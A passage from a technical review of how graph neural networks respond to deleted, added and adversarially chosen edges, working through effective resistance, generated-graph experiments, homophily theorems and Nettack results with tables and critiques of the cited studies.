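The denominator determines how far the outputs at the two ends move apart. When γ = 10, deleting the bridge makes the difference between these outputs eight times as large. If the two outputs were equal before the deletion, no node's output changes.

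The operator norm of the change is γ‖Mb‖² divided by the same denominator. The table gives both parts for the bridge and for edge 1–2, which joins two outer nodes of one triangle.

| Deleted edge | γ | γ‖Mb‖² | Denominator | Change in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 3–4 | 1 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Edge 1–2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Bridge 3–4 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.825 |
| Edge 1–2 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.355 | 0.059 |

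As γ rises from 1 to 10, the effect of deleting the bridge more than doubles, while the effect of deleting edge 1–2 falls by three-quarters. Without edge 1–2, nodes 1 and 2 can still exchange data through node 3, but the bridge is the only path between the two triangles. Deleting a bridge therefore has the most effect on models that use information from distant nodes.

The denominator is closely related to effective resistance. If every edge is a resistor of one unit, the effective resistance between two nodes is the voltage difference that appears when one unit of current enters at one node and leaves at the other. Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, write it as

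R = bᵀL⁺b

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, which inverts L on every pattern except those with eigenvalue zero. As γ grows, γbᵀMb approaches R from below, so the denominator approaches 1 − R. When separate paths join two nodes, 1/R is the sum of 1/length over the paths. A bridge has R = 1, because the only path is the edge itself. Edge 1–2 also has a detour of length 2, so R = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. An edge in one of the 16-node clusters has 14 such detours, so R = 1/8.

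Deleting one edge from such a cluster changes the filter by only 0.008 at γ = 1, about a thirtieth of the change for edge 1–2. The generated graph of Coşkun and colleagues therefore has as many detours as possible around a deleted edge, and it contains no bridges until many edges have been deleted.

Effective resistance only partly determines how much deleting an edge changes the filter. At γ = 1, the two edges in the table have the same denominator, but deleting the bridge changes the filter more because ‖Mb‖² is larger. This factor measures how widely the filter spreads a difference between the edge's two ends. For the bridge, the difference reaches all six nodes, but for edge 1–2 it stays at nodes 1 and 2. At γ = 10, deleting the bridge has 14 times the effect of deleting edge 1–2, and ‖Mb‖² accounts for more of that ratio than the denominator does.

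An edge's neighbourhood may not be enough to tell whether it is a bridge. Black and colleagues show two edges with the same curvature, a measure of how well the surrounding nodes are connected. One is a bridge, with an effective resistance of 1, while the other has a detour and an effective resistance of 3/5. Even when a detour exists, it may be too long for a model with few layers to use. In a ring of 100 nodes, the detour around each edge is 99 steps long, so a three-layer GNN gains nothing from it.

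Deleting a bridge can help or harm predictions, depending on the inputs, even when the change in the filter is the same. Suppose the input is 1 in one triangle and −1 in the other, as in the earlier examples, and γ = 10. The deletion moves the output at outer node 1 from 0.20 to 1, further from the decision boundary, because it removes data from the other class. Now suppose the second triangle's inputs are 0, so it has to receive data from the first. Deleting the bridge reduces its outputs from about 0.4 to 0, and the model has no basis for a prediction there.

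### Sparse graphs

Detours are rarer in sparse graphs. In a connected graph with n nodes, the effective resistances of all edges add up to n − 1, so their mean is about 2 divided by the mean degree. This is about 0.5 at a mean degree of 4, but only 0.06 at 33. The only edge of a degree-1 node is always a bridge, which gives low-degree nodes a disadvantage beyond the dilution effect. Deleting such an edge mostly affects the node it cuts off, but deleting a bridge between two large parts can affect every node.

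The experimental evidence is limited. In *Enhancing the Resilience of Graph Neural Networks to Topological Perturbations*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested a GCN on three graphs with randomly missing edges and, separately, with random connections.

| Graph | Mean degree of test nodes | Accuracy with missing edges | Accuracy with random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3.7 | 63% | 24% |
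| Cora | 5.0 | 70% | 48% |
| Amazon product network | 32.8 | 91% | 89% |

Accuracy rises with density in both columns, but the graphs also differ in difficulty, since GCNs are less accurate on Citeseer than on Cora even when neither graph is perturbed. The difference between the columns is more informative because it compares perturbations of the same graph. Random connections did far more harm than missing edges in the two sparse graphs, but hardly any more in the dense one.

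He and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by predicting new links for nodes with fewer than three edges. These links added almost nothing on Cora with missing edges, where accuracy reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for an earlier correction method without them.

Researchers often avoid testing graphs with disconnected parts. In *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*, Fox and Rajamanickam (2019) attached small house-shaped groups of nodes to a sparse ring and trained a GIN to recognise each node's structural position. The model was nearly perfect on the clean graph, but its average F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false classifications, fell below 50 per cent when they added 25 per cent more edges. They left deletions to future work, noting that simple deletion can break a network into many tiny clusters. *Community detection robustness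 of graph neural networks* (2025) tests deletions but discards every graph that becomes disconnected and generates a new one. This excludes the deletions that are most disruptive according to the formula.

Random deletions can also weaken the influence of distant nodes without cutting them off. In *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study DropEdge, a training method that deletes a new random set of edges in each layer. They prove that in a linear GCN with L layers, where each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours, DropEdge lowers the average influence of a node L steps away. On a long chain, for example, deleting each edge with probability 1/2 lowers a neighbour's average weight from 0.33 to 0.21, and the influence of a node six steps away falls by 94 per cent. Edges missing from the data are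 missing in every layer, which weakens distant influence more. If each edge is missing with probability 1/2, all six edges of such a path survive in only 1 of 64 cases, and otherwise the influence is zero.

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, deleting more edges during training tended to raise a GCN's accuracy on Cora and Citeseer and to lower it on Chameleon, Squirrel and TwitchDE, a network of Twitch users. They attribute the losses to a greater need for data from distant nodes in the last three graphs, but they infer this need from heterophily rather than measuring it. They restored all edges for testing, so the results concern what the models learned, not how well they cope with missing edges.

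### Robustness and unused edges

Other datasets behave like the biological networks. In *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022) perturbed 49 datasets, in some tests by deleting every edge or cutting the graph into fragments. In the 25 datasets that each consist of one large graph, no change to the edges had much effect on performance. The other 24 datasets each contain many separate graphs, and performance on one group of them, which includes the collaboration networks in COLLAB, depended strongly on the edges. A deletion test is therefore much more informative on COLLAB than on most single-graph datasets.

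Sometimes the real edges are no better than arbitrary ones. *Position* (2025) reports that replacing the edges of molecules with a fixed, regular pattern with no chemical information maintained or improved performance in five of nine experiments. On GossipCop, a fake-news dataset, *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) reports 96 per cent accuracy for the best GNN and 94 per cent for an MLP. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent after random rewiring.

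A model that can do without edges may still be vulnerable to false ones. *GraphPass* (2026) tests models that choose compiler settings from graphs of a program's possible execution paths. Without edges, a GCN reached 95 per cent accuracy, the best result in the paper, while a GAT lost six points. Both models were less accurate with random edges than with the real ones. Some of the node data, such as the number of successors, came from the original edges, so the models without edges still had some information about the structure. Similarly, in the single-edge search by Chen and colleagues, adding an edge could flip far more predictions than deleting one.

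Other models clearly rely on the graph. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025), a GCN still had an F1 score of 0.86 after all node data was replaced with noise, while logistic regression's score fell from 0.83 to 0.08. The GCN must have based its predictions on the edges, so deleting edges from that dataset would be a real test of robustness.

A fairer measure is how much of the graph's benefit remains after edges are deleted. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) compares classifiers that use information from a network of transactions with a baseline that uses only the transactions themselves. GNN embeddings still improved on the baseline with half the edges deleted, but by less than before. The benefit declined fastest for measures based on how close nodes are to each other.

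## Experiments on generated graphs

Citeseer and Squirrel differ in degree, homophily, community structure and node data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one property. Researchers therefore also generate graphs. A generator is a random procedure with settings for properties such as the number of nodes, the mean degree and the share of edges between communities. It can produce thousands of graphs, including some with combinations of properties missing from the usual datasets. When researchers change one setting and keep the others fixed, they can attribute a difference in stability to that setting only if it does not alter several properties at once.

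### The Delft experiment

Colakoglu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) covers 5,000 generated graphs. Half came from a degree-corrected stochastic block model, which gives each node a community and its own expected degree. The other half came from the Lancichinetti–Fortunato–Radicchi (LFR) generator, which gives most nodes a low degree and a few a high one, and makes most communities small and a few large. Its mixing parameter is the share of each node's edges that lead to other communities.

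The graphs had 256 to 1,024 nodes, eight classes that matched the communities, and a target mean degree of 20 to 40. Each node had 16 features, drawn at random around the centre of its class. The distance between centres was typically at least 14 times the standard deviation of a feature within a class, so a model could have identified a node's class from its features alone.

Colakoglu trained a separate model on each graph, using the same four-layer design. Three layers were graph filters that each combined data from up to three steps away, and the fourth was a linear classifier. Colakoglu then tested each model on graphs with 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the edges randomly added, deleted or rewired, using 15 random versions of each combination, and measured the relative change in the model's output, not its accuracy.

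| Property | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| Assortativity | More change under addition, less under deletion |
| Density | More change under deletion |
| Edge connectivity | Less change under deletion, and less variation |
| Closeness centrality | Less change under small deletions, more under large ones, especially in dense graphs |
| Diameter | Inconclusive |

Rewiring had an effect between those of addition and deletion, and closer to that of addition.

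The result for assortativity under addition surprised Colakoglu, who suggests that a model relies more on edges when they carry more information about the classes. A simpler explanation is that if all of a node's neighbours belong to its class, deleting one hardly changes their average, but a random new neighbour belongs to another class about seven times in eight.

Few of the graphs had low assortativity. In the block model, if two nodes in the same class are x times as likely to be linked as two nodes in different classes, eight equal classes give an assortativity of about (x − 1)/(x + 7). Colakoglu drew x uniformly from 1 to 100, so only about 9 per cent of these graphs should have had an assortativity below 0.53. The LFR graphs all had values between 0.85 and 0.89. Their mixing parameter was meant to range from 0 to 1, which should have produced much lower values too.

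### Density and graph size

Colakoglu attributes the density result to the number of nodes that exchange data. In a dense graph, each node receives data from many others, so a deletion cuts more of these connections.

A simple averaging model gives the opposite result. Suppose a node averages the data of d neighbours, whose values have standard deviation σ, and loses a random share s of them. The typical change in the average is

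σ √( s / ((1 − s)d) )

With 10 per cent of the neighbours missing, this is 0.075σ at degree 20 and 0.053σ at degree 40. A higher degree should therefore make the output more stable, even when every node loses the same share of its edges.

Graph size may explain the conflict. Density is the mean degree divided by n − 1, where n is the number of nodes. The target mean degree varied by a factor of two, but the number of nodes varied by a factor of four, so the denser graphs were often the smaller ones. At a mean degree of 30, the density is 0.118 with 256 nodes and 0.029 with 1,024 nodes. Models for the smaller graphs also had fewer nodes to learn from, since they were trained on 70 per cent of the nodes, which is 179 in the smallest graphs and 717 in the largest. Differences in density, graph size or the number of training nodes could each have produced the trend.

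The results for diameter and edge connectivity have a similar problem, because the two generators produced graphs whose values hardly overlap. The block-model graphs had diameters of 3 to 8 and edge connectivities of up to 21. The LFR graphs had diameters of 7 to 17, and all of them had an edge connectivity of 0. Comparing low with high diameters therefore mostly means comparing the generators. Colakoglu notes that neither generator produced graphs with both a high density and a high diameter, which is why the result for diameter is inconclusive. The edge connectivity analysis is somewhat better controlled, because it examines the density trend separately in graphs with different edge connectivities.

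The thesis's table of graph properties also contains at least one error. It gives the block-model graphs a mean density of 0.0125, which is below their minimum of 0.0254. The lowest density for the LFR graphs, 0.0096, implies a mean degree below 10 even with 1,024 nodes, although the target was at least 20.

### Results on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed

Colakoglu repeated the experiment on three citation networks, with 100 random versions of each perturbation. The table gives the mean relative change in the output for the smallest and largest perturbations.

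| Perturbation | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1% | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.109 |
| Add 20% | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.397 |
| Delete 1% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Delete 20% | 0.205 | 0.255 | 0.153 |
| Rewire 1% | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.041 |
| Rewire 20% | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.229 |

On every graph, adding edges changed the output more than deleting the same number. On Cora, the change from adding edges was more than five times as large at 1 per cent and almost three times as large at 20 per cent.

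The trends from the generated graphs did not predict how the real graphs would rank by amount of change under addition. Colakoglu expected Cora to change most and Citeseer least, based on their assortativity and closeness centrality, but Citeseer changed most, or as much as Cora, and Pubmed changed least. The thesis text ranks Pubmed as the least stable of the three and Citeseer as the most stable, which contradicts its own table, where Pubmed changes least in all twelve combinations. The ranking roughly follows the size of the change, so Colakoglu may have confused change with stability.

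Colakoglu suggests that disconnected parts explain the failed prediction. Citeseer has 438 of them, Cora 78 and Pubmed one, and a new edge can join parts that previously exchanged no data. This is plausible, but the thesis does not test it. Disconnected parts may also have distorted the prediction itself. Citeseer has the highest closeness centrality of the three graphs, 0.35, despite having the largest diameter, 28. This could happen if the calculation counts distances only within each part, because two nodes connected only to each other would have the highest possible closeness.

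The real graphs are also much sparser than the generated ones. Their densities are between 0.0005 and 0.0029, while the lowest density among the generated graphs is 0.0096. Mean degree is a better comparison because it does not depend on graph size. The node and edge counts in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) give mean degrees of 2.9 for Citeseer, 4.0 for Cora and 4.5 for Pubmed, far below the target of 20 to 40.

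These figures also give reason to doubt Colakoglu's explanation that Pubmed changed little under deletion because its density is low. Pubmed's density is low because it has 19,717 nodes, but its mean degree is the highest of the three graphs. At 1 per cent addition and 20 per cent deletion, the graphs with higher mean degrees changed less, which is consistent with dilution. However, three graphs would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in their node data and classes.

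### Edges between communities

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, generated LFR graphs that differed only in the share of edges between communities, which ranged from 0 to 0.10. They then tested a GCN on these graphs in a poisoning setting. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. The Nettack figures are for target nodes, and the others are for the whole graph.

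| Perturbation | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| Random, 10% of edges | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Metattack, 5% of edges | 71.8% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| Metattack, 10% of edges | 70.5% | 70.6% | 64.1% | 77.1% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Nettack, 2 changes per target | 50.1% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
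| Nettack, 4 changes per target | 14.7% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 93.2% | 79.8% | 71.1% |

Accuracy under attack often peaked at a share of 0.06. Wu and colleagues conclude that very regular graphs make models less robust. In their view, a model overfits when all neighbourhoods look alike, a few edges between communities help it generalise, and too many add noise.

But accuracy without perturbation follows a similar curve, so the loss of accuracy is a better measure of robustness. When Metattack changed 10 per cent of the edges, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the graph with no edges between communities, by 4.9 points at a share of 0.02 and by about 12 to 13 points at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10. Apart from the result at 0.06, the most regular graph lost the least accuracy, which is the opposite of the conclusion. At every share, random changes lowered accuracy by less than half a point from that graph's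 unperturbed baseline.

The result at 0.06 is doubtful. Metattack slightly raised accuracy there, to about 13 points above the values on either side. The Nettack results look even less consistent, because at shares of 0.06 and above the model was far more accurate after four changes per target than after two. A misplaced decimal point could explain this. If the last three values were 9.3, 8.0 and 7.1 per cent, the row would fall steadily from 14.7, and the peak at 0.06 would disappear. This is a guess, but the printed values are not reliable evidence of a peak.

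Small differences in the other rows may be noise. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on the unperturbed graphs twice, once for Metattack and once for the random changes, and the two averages at 0.04 differ by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the loss from the weaker Metattack perturbation. The graph with a share of 0 is also a special case because its communities are disconnected from each other, so the first few edges between them change both the mix of neighbours and the connectivity of the graph.

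Wu and colleagues see further support in adversarial training. They added adversarial examples to the training data for four real graphs, and accuracy peaked when these made up 4 or 6 per cent of the data. It rose from 73.7 to 77.3 per cent on Pubmed, but by only half a percentage point on Cora. With 10 per cent adversarial examples, accuracy on both graphs was lower than with none. This suggests that some irregularity in the training data can help, but it does not show that graphs with more edges between communities are more robust.

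### Why structural properties change together

Changing one setting of a graph generator often changes several properties of the graph. *Are GNNs doomed by the topology of their input graph?* (2025) varies one setting at a time from a basic graph of 1,500 nodes in two classes, with an edge probability of 0.5 within a class and 0.1 between classes. Raising the probability between classes to 0.9 lowers the share of edges within classes from 83 to 36 per cent, but it also raises the mean degree from about 450 to 1,050, so a change in the results could come from either.

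Colakoglu's block model avoids this problem by lowering the number of edges within classes whenever it raises the number between them, so the expected mean degree stays the same. But homophily and community structure still change together. For r equal communities and a mean degree d, the algebraic connectivity of the average graph, in which each edge has its probability as a weight, is

rd / (x + r − 1)

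With eight communities and a mean degree of 30, it falls from 30 to 2.2 as x rises from 1 to 100. The more assortative graphs are therefore also closer to splitting into separate communities, and an edge between communities has a larger effect on the smooth patterns of these graphs.

Path length depends on several of these properties. Adding edges shortens paths, adding nodes lengthens them, and concentrating edges within communities leaves fewer routes between distant nodes. Closeness centrality and diameter therefore cannot vary freely once the other settings are fixed.

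To separate the properties, researchers need pairs of graphs that differ in as little as possible.

| Property to test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph size | Mean degree, homophily | Number of nodes, and so density |
| Mean degree | Number of nodes, homophily | Number of edges |
| Spread of degrees | Number of nodes, mean degree, homophily | How evenly the edges are shared out |
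| Homophily | Every edge | Which nodes have which class |
| Path length and triangles | Every node's degree | Which nodes are joined |

Some experiments compare generated graphs whose nodes have the same degrees, though not always to study robustness. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) includes a control group of random graphs with 100 nodes, 300 edges and exactly six edges at every node, so only the wiring and the number of triangles vary. By contrast, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong tested their degree bound on generated graphs that differed in both the mean and the spread of their degrees.

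Experiments also need to control for how the budget is defined. *Motif-based filtrations for persistent homology* (2026) deletes edges from three types of generated graph with 100 nodes and similar mean degrees, and finds that denser graphs are less sensitive. This is the opposite of Colakoglu's result, but the experiment measures changes in a summary of the graph's shape instead of a GNN's output. It also sets the budget as a number of edges, not a percentage. The sparsest random graphs have about 198 edges and the densest about 990, so deleting 20 edges removes about 10 per cent of the edges in the sparsest graphs and 2 per cent in the densest. Testing both kinds of budget would show how much of the difference comes from this choice.

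### Studies with better controls

Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad varied homophily without changing any edges. They generated graphs with 1,200 nodes and a mean degree of about 10, divided the nodes into two classes that followed the graph's structure, and then swapped class labels between nodes to lower the homophily. They also varied how well the node data identified the class, from not at all to about 90 per cent accuracy.

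The experiments used two generators that give nodes similar degrees (Erdős–Rényi and Watts–Strogatz) and two that give them very unequal ones (Barabási–Albert and LFR). Only the Watts–Strogatz and LFR graphs have many triangles. In a poisoning setting, Nettack changed edges around the target's neighbours rather than at the target itself. The outcome measure was the number of changes the attacker needed for a given chance of success, averaged over 25 targets.

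Miller and colleagues compared ways of choosing the labelled training nodes, so their experiment does not rank the graphs by robustness. They tested random choice against choosing the nodes of highest degree and choosing nodes so that as many others as possible had labelled neighbours. With high homophily and no node data, both alternatives to random choice made attacks harder on all four types of graph. With low homophily and highly informative node data, they still helped somewhat on the graphs with similar degrees, but were slightly harmful on those with very unequal degrees. Miller and colleagues suggest that low-degree nodes attached to hubs are harder to classify when homophily is low, and that the alternatives rarely select these nodes.

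The Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs are the easiest to compare. They have the same number of nodes, similar mean degrees, few triangles and the same range of homophily, so the spread of degrees is the most likely reason for the difference. The Watts–Strogatz graphs are harder to compare because their classes can be almost perfectly separated, so "high homophily" means something different for them. Even when the graph stayed the same, adding node data that did not help to identify the class made most of the models easier to attack.

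Other studies control graph structure but measure different outcomes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses contextual stochastic block models, in which a node's class determines both its edge probabilities and the distribution of its data. Higher density and homophily strengthened a GCN's guarantees against false training labels, but these guarantees do not cover changed edges. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* compares graphs with weak and strong communities under Nettack and Metattack. DMoN, a model that finds communities without labels, lost little performance on either kind of graph, which is evidence more about DMoN than about the graphs.

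In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) built a generator with separate settings for homophily, mean degree and the spread of degrees. They checked it by generating 100 families of 30 graphs with random settings and comparing the settings with the measured properties. Homophily and mean degree followed their settings closely, with slight deviations at the extremes. The same kind of check would have revealed the problems with Colakoglu's LFR graphs.

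They then trained models on one family of graphs and tested them on another whose homophily differed by 0.1 or whose mean degree differed by 4. Raising a low homophily could reduce a model's accuracy, while raising a moderate one could improve it. A single trend line across all graphs could hide this reversal. Because the test graphs were new, the results show the effect of a shift between training and test data, not of changing edges in a given graph.

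Van Langendonck and colleagues also found that homophily and mean degree affected accuracy much more when a model was trained and tested on a single graph than when it learned from a family of 1,000 graphs. Colakoglu trained each model on a single graph, as did Wu and colleagues, so their results may not carry over to models that learn from many graphs.

Statistical analysis can separate the effects of some properties after an experiment. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses regression to relate the performance of GNNs to many properties of the datasets at once. The same method could test whether Colakoglu's density trend remains after accounting for the number of nodes, since the graphs, models and measurements are public. But regression cannot show what happens in dense graphs with a high diameter, because Colakoglu's dataset contains none.

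Statistical trends also do not always carry over between datasets. *OmicsGBench* (2026) compares GNNs with an MLP on biological data and finds almost no overall association between the GNNs' advantage and the graph's density, diameter or clustering. Within individual datasets, the correlation between this advantage and clustering ranges from −0.44 to +0.72, but of these two values only +0.72 is statistically significant.

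Testing every combination of settings avoids much of this difficulty. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (2026) uses the GraphUniverse generator with all twelve combinations of three levels of homophily, two of mean degree and two of degree spread. It measures performance on unperturbed graphs. One could also add and delete edges in the same twelve groups and record both the change in the output and the loss of accuracy. This would show whether the effect of homophily on robustness depends on degree.

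## Edges within and between classes

Attacks on citation networks mostly add edges between nodes of different classes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) tried to prove why in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* and asked whether the same holds on heterophilous graphs. They measured homophily by h, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. In a graph with C classes of equal size, edges placed at random would give an h of about 1/C, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.2 for five.

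### A node with three neighbours of its own class

In the earlier averaging example, class A nodes have a value of 1, class B nodes have a value of −1, and the prediction is A when the output is positive. Here, the target and its three neighbours are all in class A. The table shows what happens as an attacker adds edges between the target and class B nodes. The last column is for a different design, explained below.

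| Edges added to class B | Average of all values, the node's own included | Half the node's own value, half its neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.38 |

The fourth edge brings the average to zero and the fifth makes it negative. Deleting edges does not change the average here, because every remaining value is 1.

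Deletions matter only when the neighbourhood is mixed. If the node has one neighbour of class B, its average is 3/5, or 0.60. Deleting an edge to class A gives 2/4, or 0.50, while adding a second edge to class B gives 2/6, or 0.33. Both changes lower the sum from 3 to 2, but the addition lowers the average more because it divides that sum by 6 instead of 4. An attacker can also run out of edges to delete.

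### Why cross-class edges do harm on homophilous graphs

Zhu and colleagues' theorems cover a much simplified setting:

- The model takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours twice, then multiplies by a learned weight matrix. It has no nonlinearity.
- Each node's data have one entry per class, and the entry for the node's own class is larger than the others. The data therefore identify the class perfectly.
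- The target, the training nodes and the nodes near them all have degree d. A share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The attacker changes one connection after training and tries to lower the target's classification margin. The node at the other end, called the gambit node, has degree d_a.

By Theorem 1, if h is at least 1/C, an attack lowers the margin only if it adds an edge to another class or removes one within the target's class. By the same theorem, changing an edge at the target does more harm than changing one further away.

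The argument starts with the first round of averaging. In the result, a node's own class leads each other class by an amount proportional to

m(d) = [1 + d(hC − 1)/(C − 1)] / (d + 1)

The 1 comes from the node's own data, and the other term is the surplus of same-class neighbours. After the second round, the lead is proportional to m(d)², and training scales that lead up to a margin of 1.

A new edge to node u then affects the target in two ways. The data of u enter the target's first average, which has a weight of 1/(d + 1) in the second. The first average of u also enters the target's second average directly. The total pull towards u's class is proportional to

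1/(d + 1) + m(d_a)

When h is at least 1/C, both terms are positive, so a neighbour from another class pulls the target away from its own class and a neighbour from the same class pulls it towards that class. Removing the edge to either kind of neighbour has the opposite effect. If u is connected to one of the target's neighbours instead of to the target itself, it has less effect, because its data reach the target only through that neighbour's average.

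The proof assumes that a new edge leaves all existing weights unchanged, but a real average would reduce them. The difference matters near chance level. For example, with two classes, h = 0.5 and a target of degree 1, adding a same-class neighbour that has many mixed neighbours lowers the lead from 0.25 to 0.22 once the weights adjust. The proof also sets the new edge's weight by the gambit node's degree, while in a plain average it would depend on the target's degree. This choice affects the size of the harm but not the sign of the pull.

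### How degree reverses the result on heterophilous graphs

When h is below chance level, hC − 1 is negative, so m(d_a) can be negative too. A well-connected node then has so many neighbours from other classes that its own class contributes less to its average than the others do.

With two classes, h = 0.2 and a target of degree 10, the pull of a gambit node of degree 1 towards its own class is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, so an edge from the target to a node of the other class does harm. If the gambit node has degree 10, the pull is 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36, and an edge to a node of the target's own class does harm instead, because that node mostly passes on data from the other class.

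Theorem 2 gives the exact conditions. Only cross-class additions and within-class deletions do harm if the target's degree is at most C − 2, or if the gambit node's degree is below

(d + 2)(C − 1) / (d − C + 2)

The direction reverses when the target and the gambit node both have high enough degree and homophily (h) is low enough. With two classes and a target of degree 10, h must be below 0.18 if the gambit node has degree 2, and below 0.40 if it has degree 10.

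### Which edges Nettack adds

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions by using Nettack to change one edge at each of 60 random targets, three times per graph. They used three citation networks, FB100 (Facebook friendships at one university in 2005, with gender as the class) and Snap (a sample of patent citations, with the grant period as the class). The table covers successful attacks on targets that the surrogate GCN had classified correctly.

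| Graph | Classes | Homophily | Effective attacks | Cross-class by true label | Cross-class by predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.80 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 121 | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 2 | 0.53 | 112 | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 5 | 0.13 | 51 | 65% | 100% |

All but one of the 587 changes added an edge. On the citation networks, the added edges all joined nodes from different classes, as Theorem 1 predicts. On FB100, Nettack joined nodes from different true classes no more often than random choice would. However, it always joined nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes, because an attack exploits what the model has learned, including its mistakes.

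These results do not test the reversal in Theorem 2. FB100's homophily is slightly above chance, so Theorem 1 applies to it. At Snap's homophily, according to the formula, adding a same-class edge can be harmful only if the target has at least 12 edges, and the mean degree is 5.3. Almost all the gambit nodes Nettack chose also had only one or two edges.

*Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu and Ai, 2024) reports that poisoning attacks on Squirrel lowered accuracy while raising homophily. This resembles the reversal, since Squirrel is dense. But Squirrel's homophily is 0.22, just above the chance level of 0.2 for its five classes, so neither theorem predicts the result.

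On Chameleon, Zhu and Ai found that nodes linked by false edges had data about as similar as nodes linked by real edges, but much less similar neighbourhoods. Defences such as Jaccard and GNNGuard, which look for edges between dissimilar nodes, therefore have little basis for detecting false edges on this dataset. Zhu and Ai also offer a proof that attacks favour dissimilar neighbourhoods, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements because it weights each pair of nodes by a product of their prediction errors, which can be positive or negative.

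### Keeping a node's own data separate

A GCN mixes a node's data with its neighbours' before applying the learned weights, so later steps cannot separate them. Zhu and colleagues propose processing the two separately, a design that researchers had already developed for heterophilous graphs. GraphSAGE, for example, places a node's own vector next to the average of its neighbours' vectors and learns different weights for each. H2GCN keeps the vector computed from the node's own data alongside the results of every layer.

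Changing edges cannot alter the part computed from the node's own data. The last column of the first table shows the effect when each part has half the weight. The neighbours' average cannot fall below −1, so the output stays positive however many edges the attacker adds.

Theorem 3 compares a plain average with a layer that gives the node's own data a fixed weight α and its neighbours' data the remaining weight. If homophily is above chance level and α is larger than the node's weight in the plain average, a harmful edge raises the loss less than it would with the plain average. With two classes, homophily h = 0.8 and degree 3, raising α from 1/4 to 1/2 reduces the increase in loss by 42 per cent. The proof covers a single layer.

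By this measure, the safest choice is α = 1, which ignores the graph. This has no downside under the theorem's assumption that each node's data identify its class perfectly. If the node in the example had the misleading value −1, its three neighbours would still bring the plain average to 0.5, which is on the correct side. The half-and-half design would give 0, which favours neither class.

### Accuracy under attack

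In the main experiment, Nettack had a budget equal to each target's degree, and every model was trained on the perturbed graph. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly without and with the attack.

| Model | Separates own data | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 83 → 18 | 73 → 21 | 56 → 0 | 31 → 2 |
| GPR-GNN | Yes | 82 → 22 | 68 → 24 | 57 → 3 | 28 → 4 |
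| GraphSAGE | Yes | 82 → 37 | 71 → 32 | 60 → 34 | 24 → 17 |
| H2GCN | Yes | 83 → 39 | 69 → 27 | 61 → 28 | 30 → 13 |
| CPGNN | Yes | 82 → 47 | 73 → 41 | 66 → 49 | 29 → 22 |
| APPNP | Yes | 72 → 58 | 68 → 56 | 59 → 37 | 28 → 25 |
| GNNGuard | No | 77 → 58 | 68 → 59 | 67 → 1 | 28 → 9 |
| GCN-SVD | No | 76 → 53 | 59 → 29 | 51 → 42 | 28 → 25 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | Yes | 77 → 72 | 70 → 68 | 60 → 60 | 27 → 27 |
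| MLP, no edges | – | 64 | 71 | 58 | 30 |

Under attack, all the models that keep a node's own data separate from its neighbours' data did better than the GCN, by between 2 points (GPR-GNN on Snap) and 60 points (GraphSAGE-SVD on FB100). No model with this design alone beat the MLP. GraphSAGE-SVD, which adds the low-rank defence, beat it only on Cora and FB100.

APPNP's results show how much the weight on a node's own data matters. Zhu and colleagues set this weight to 0.9, so the node's neighbours contribute only a tenth at each step. APPNP lost little accuracy under attack, but it was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the GCN on the clean version of Cora.

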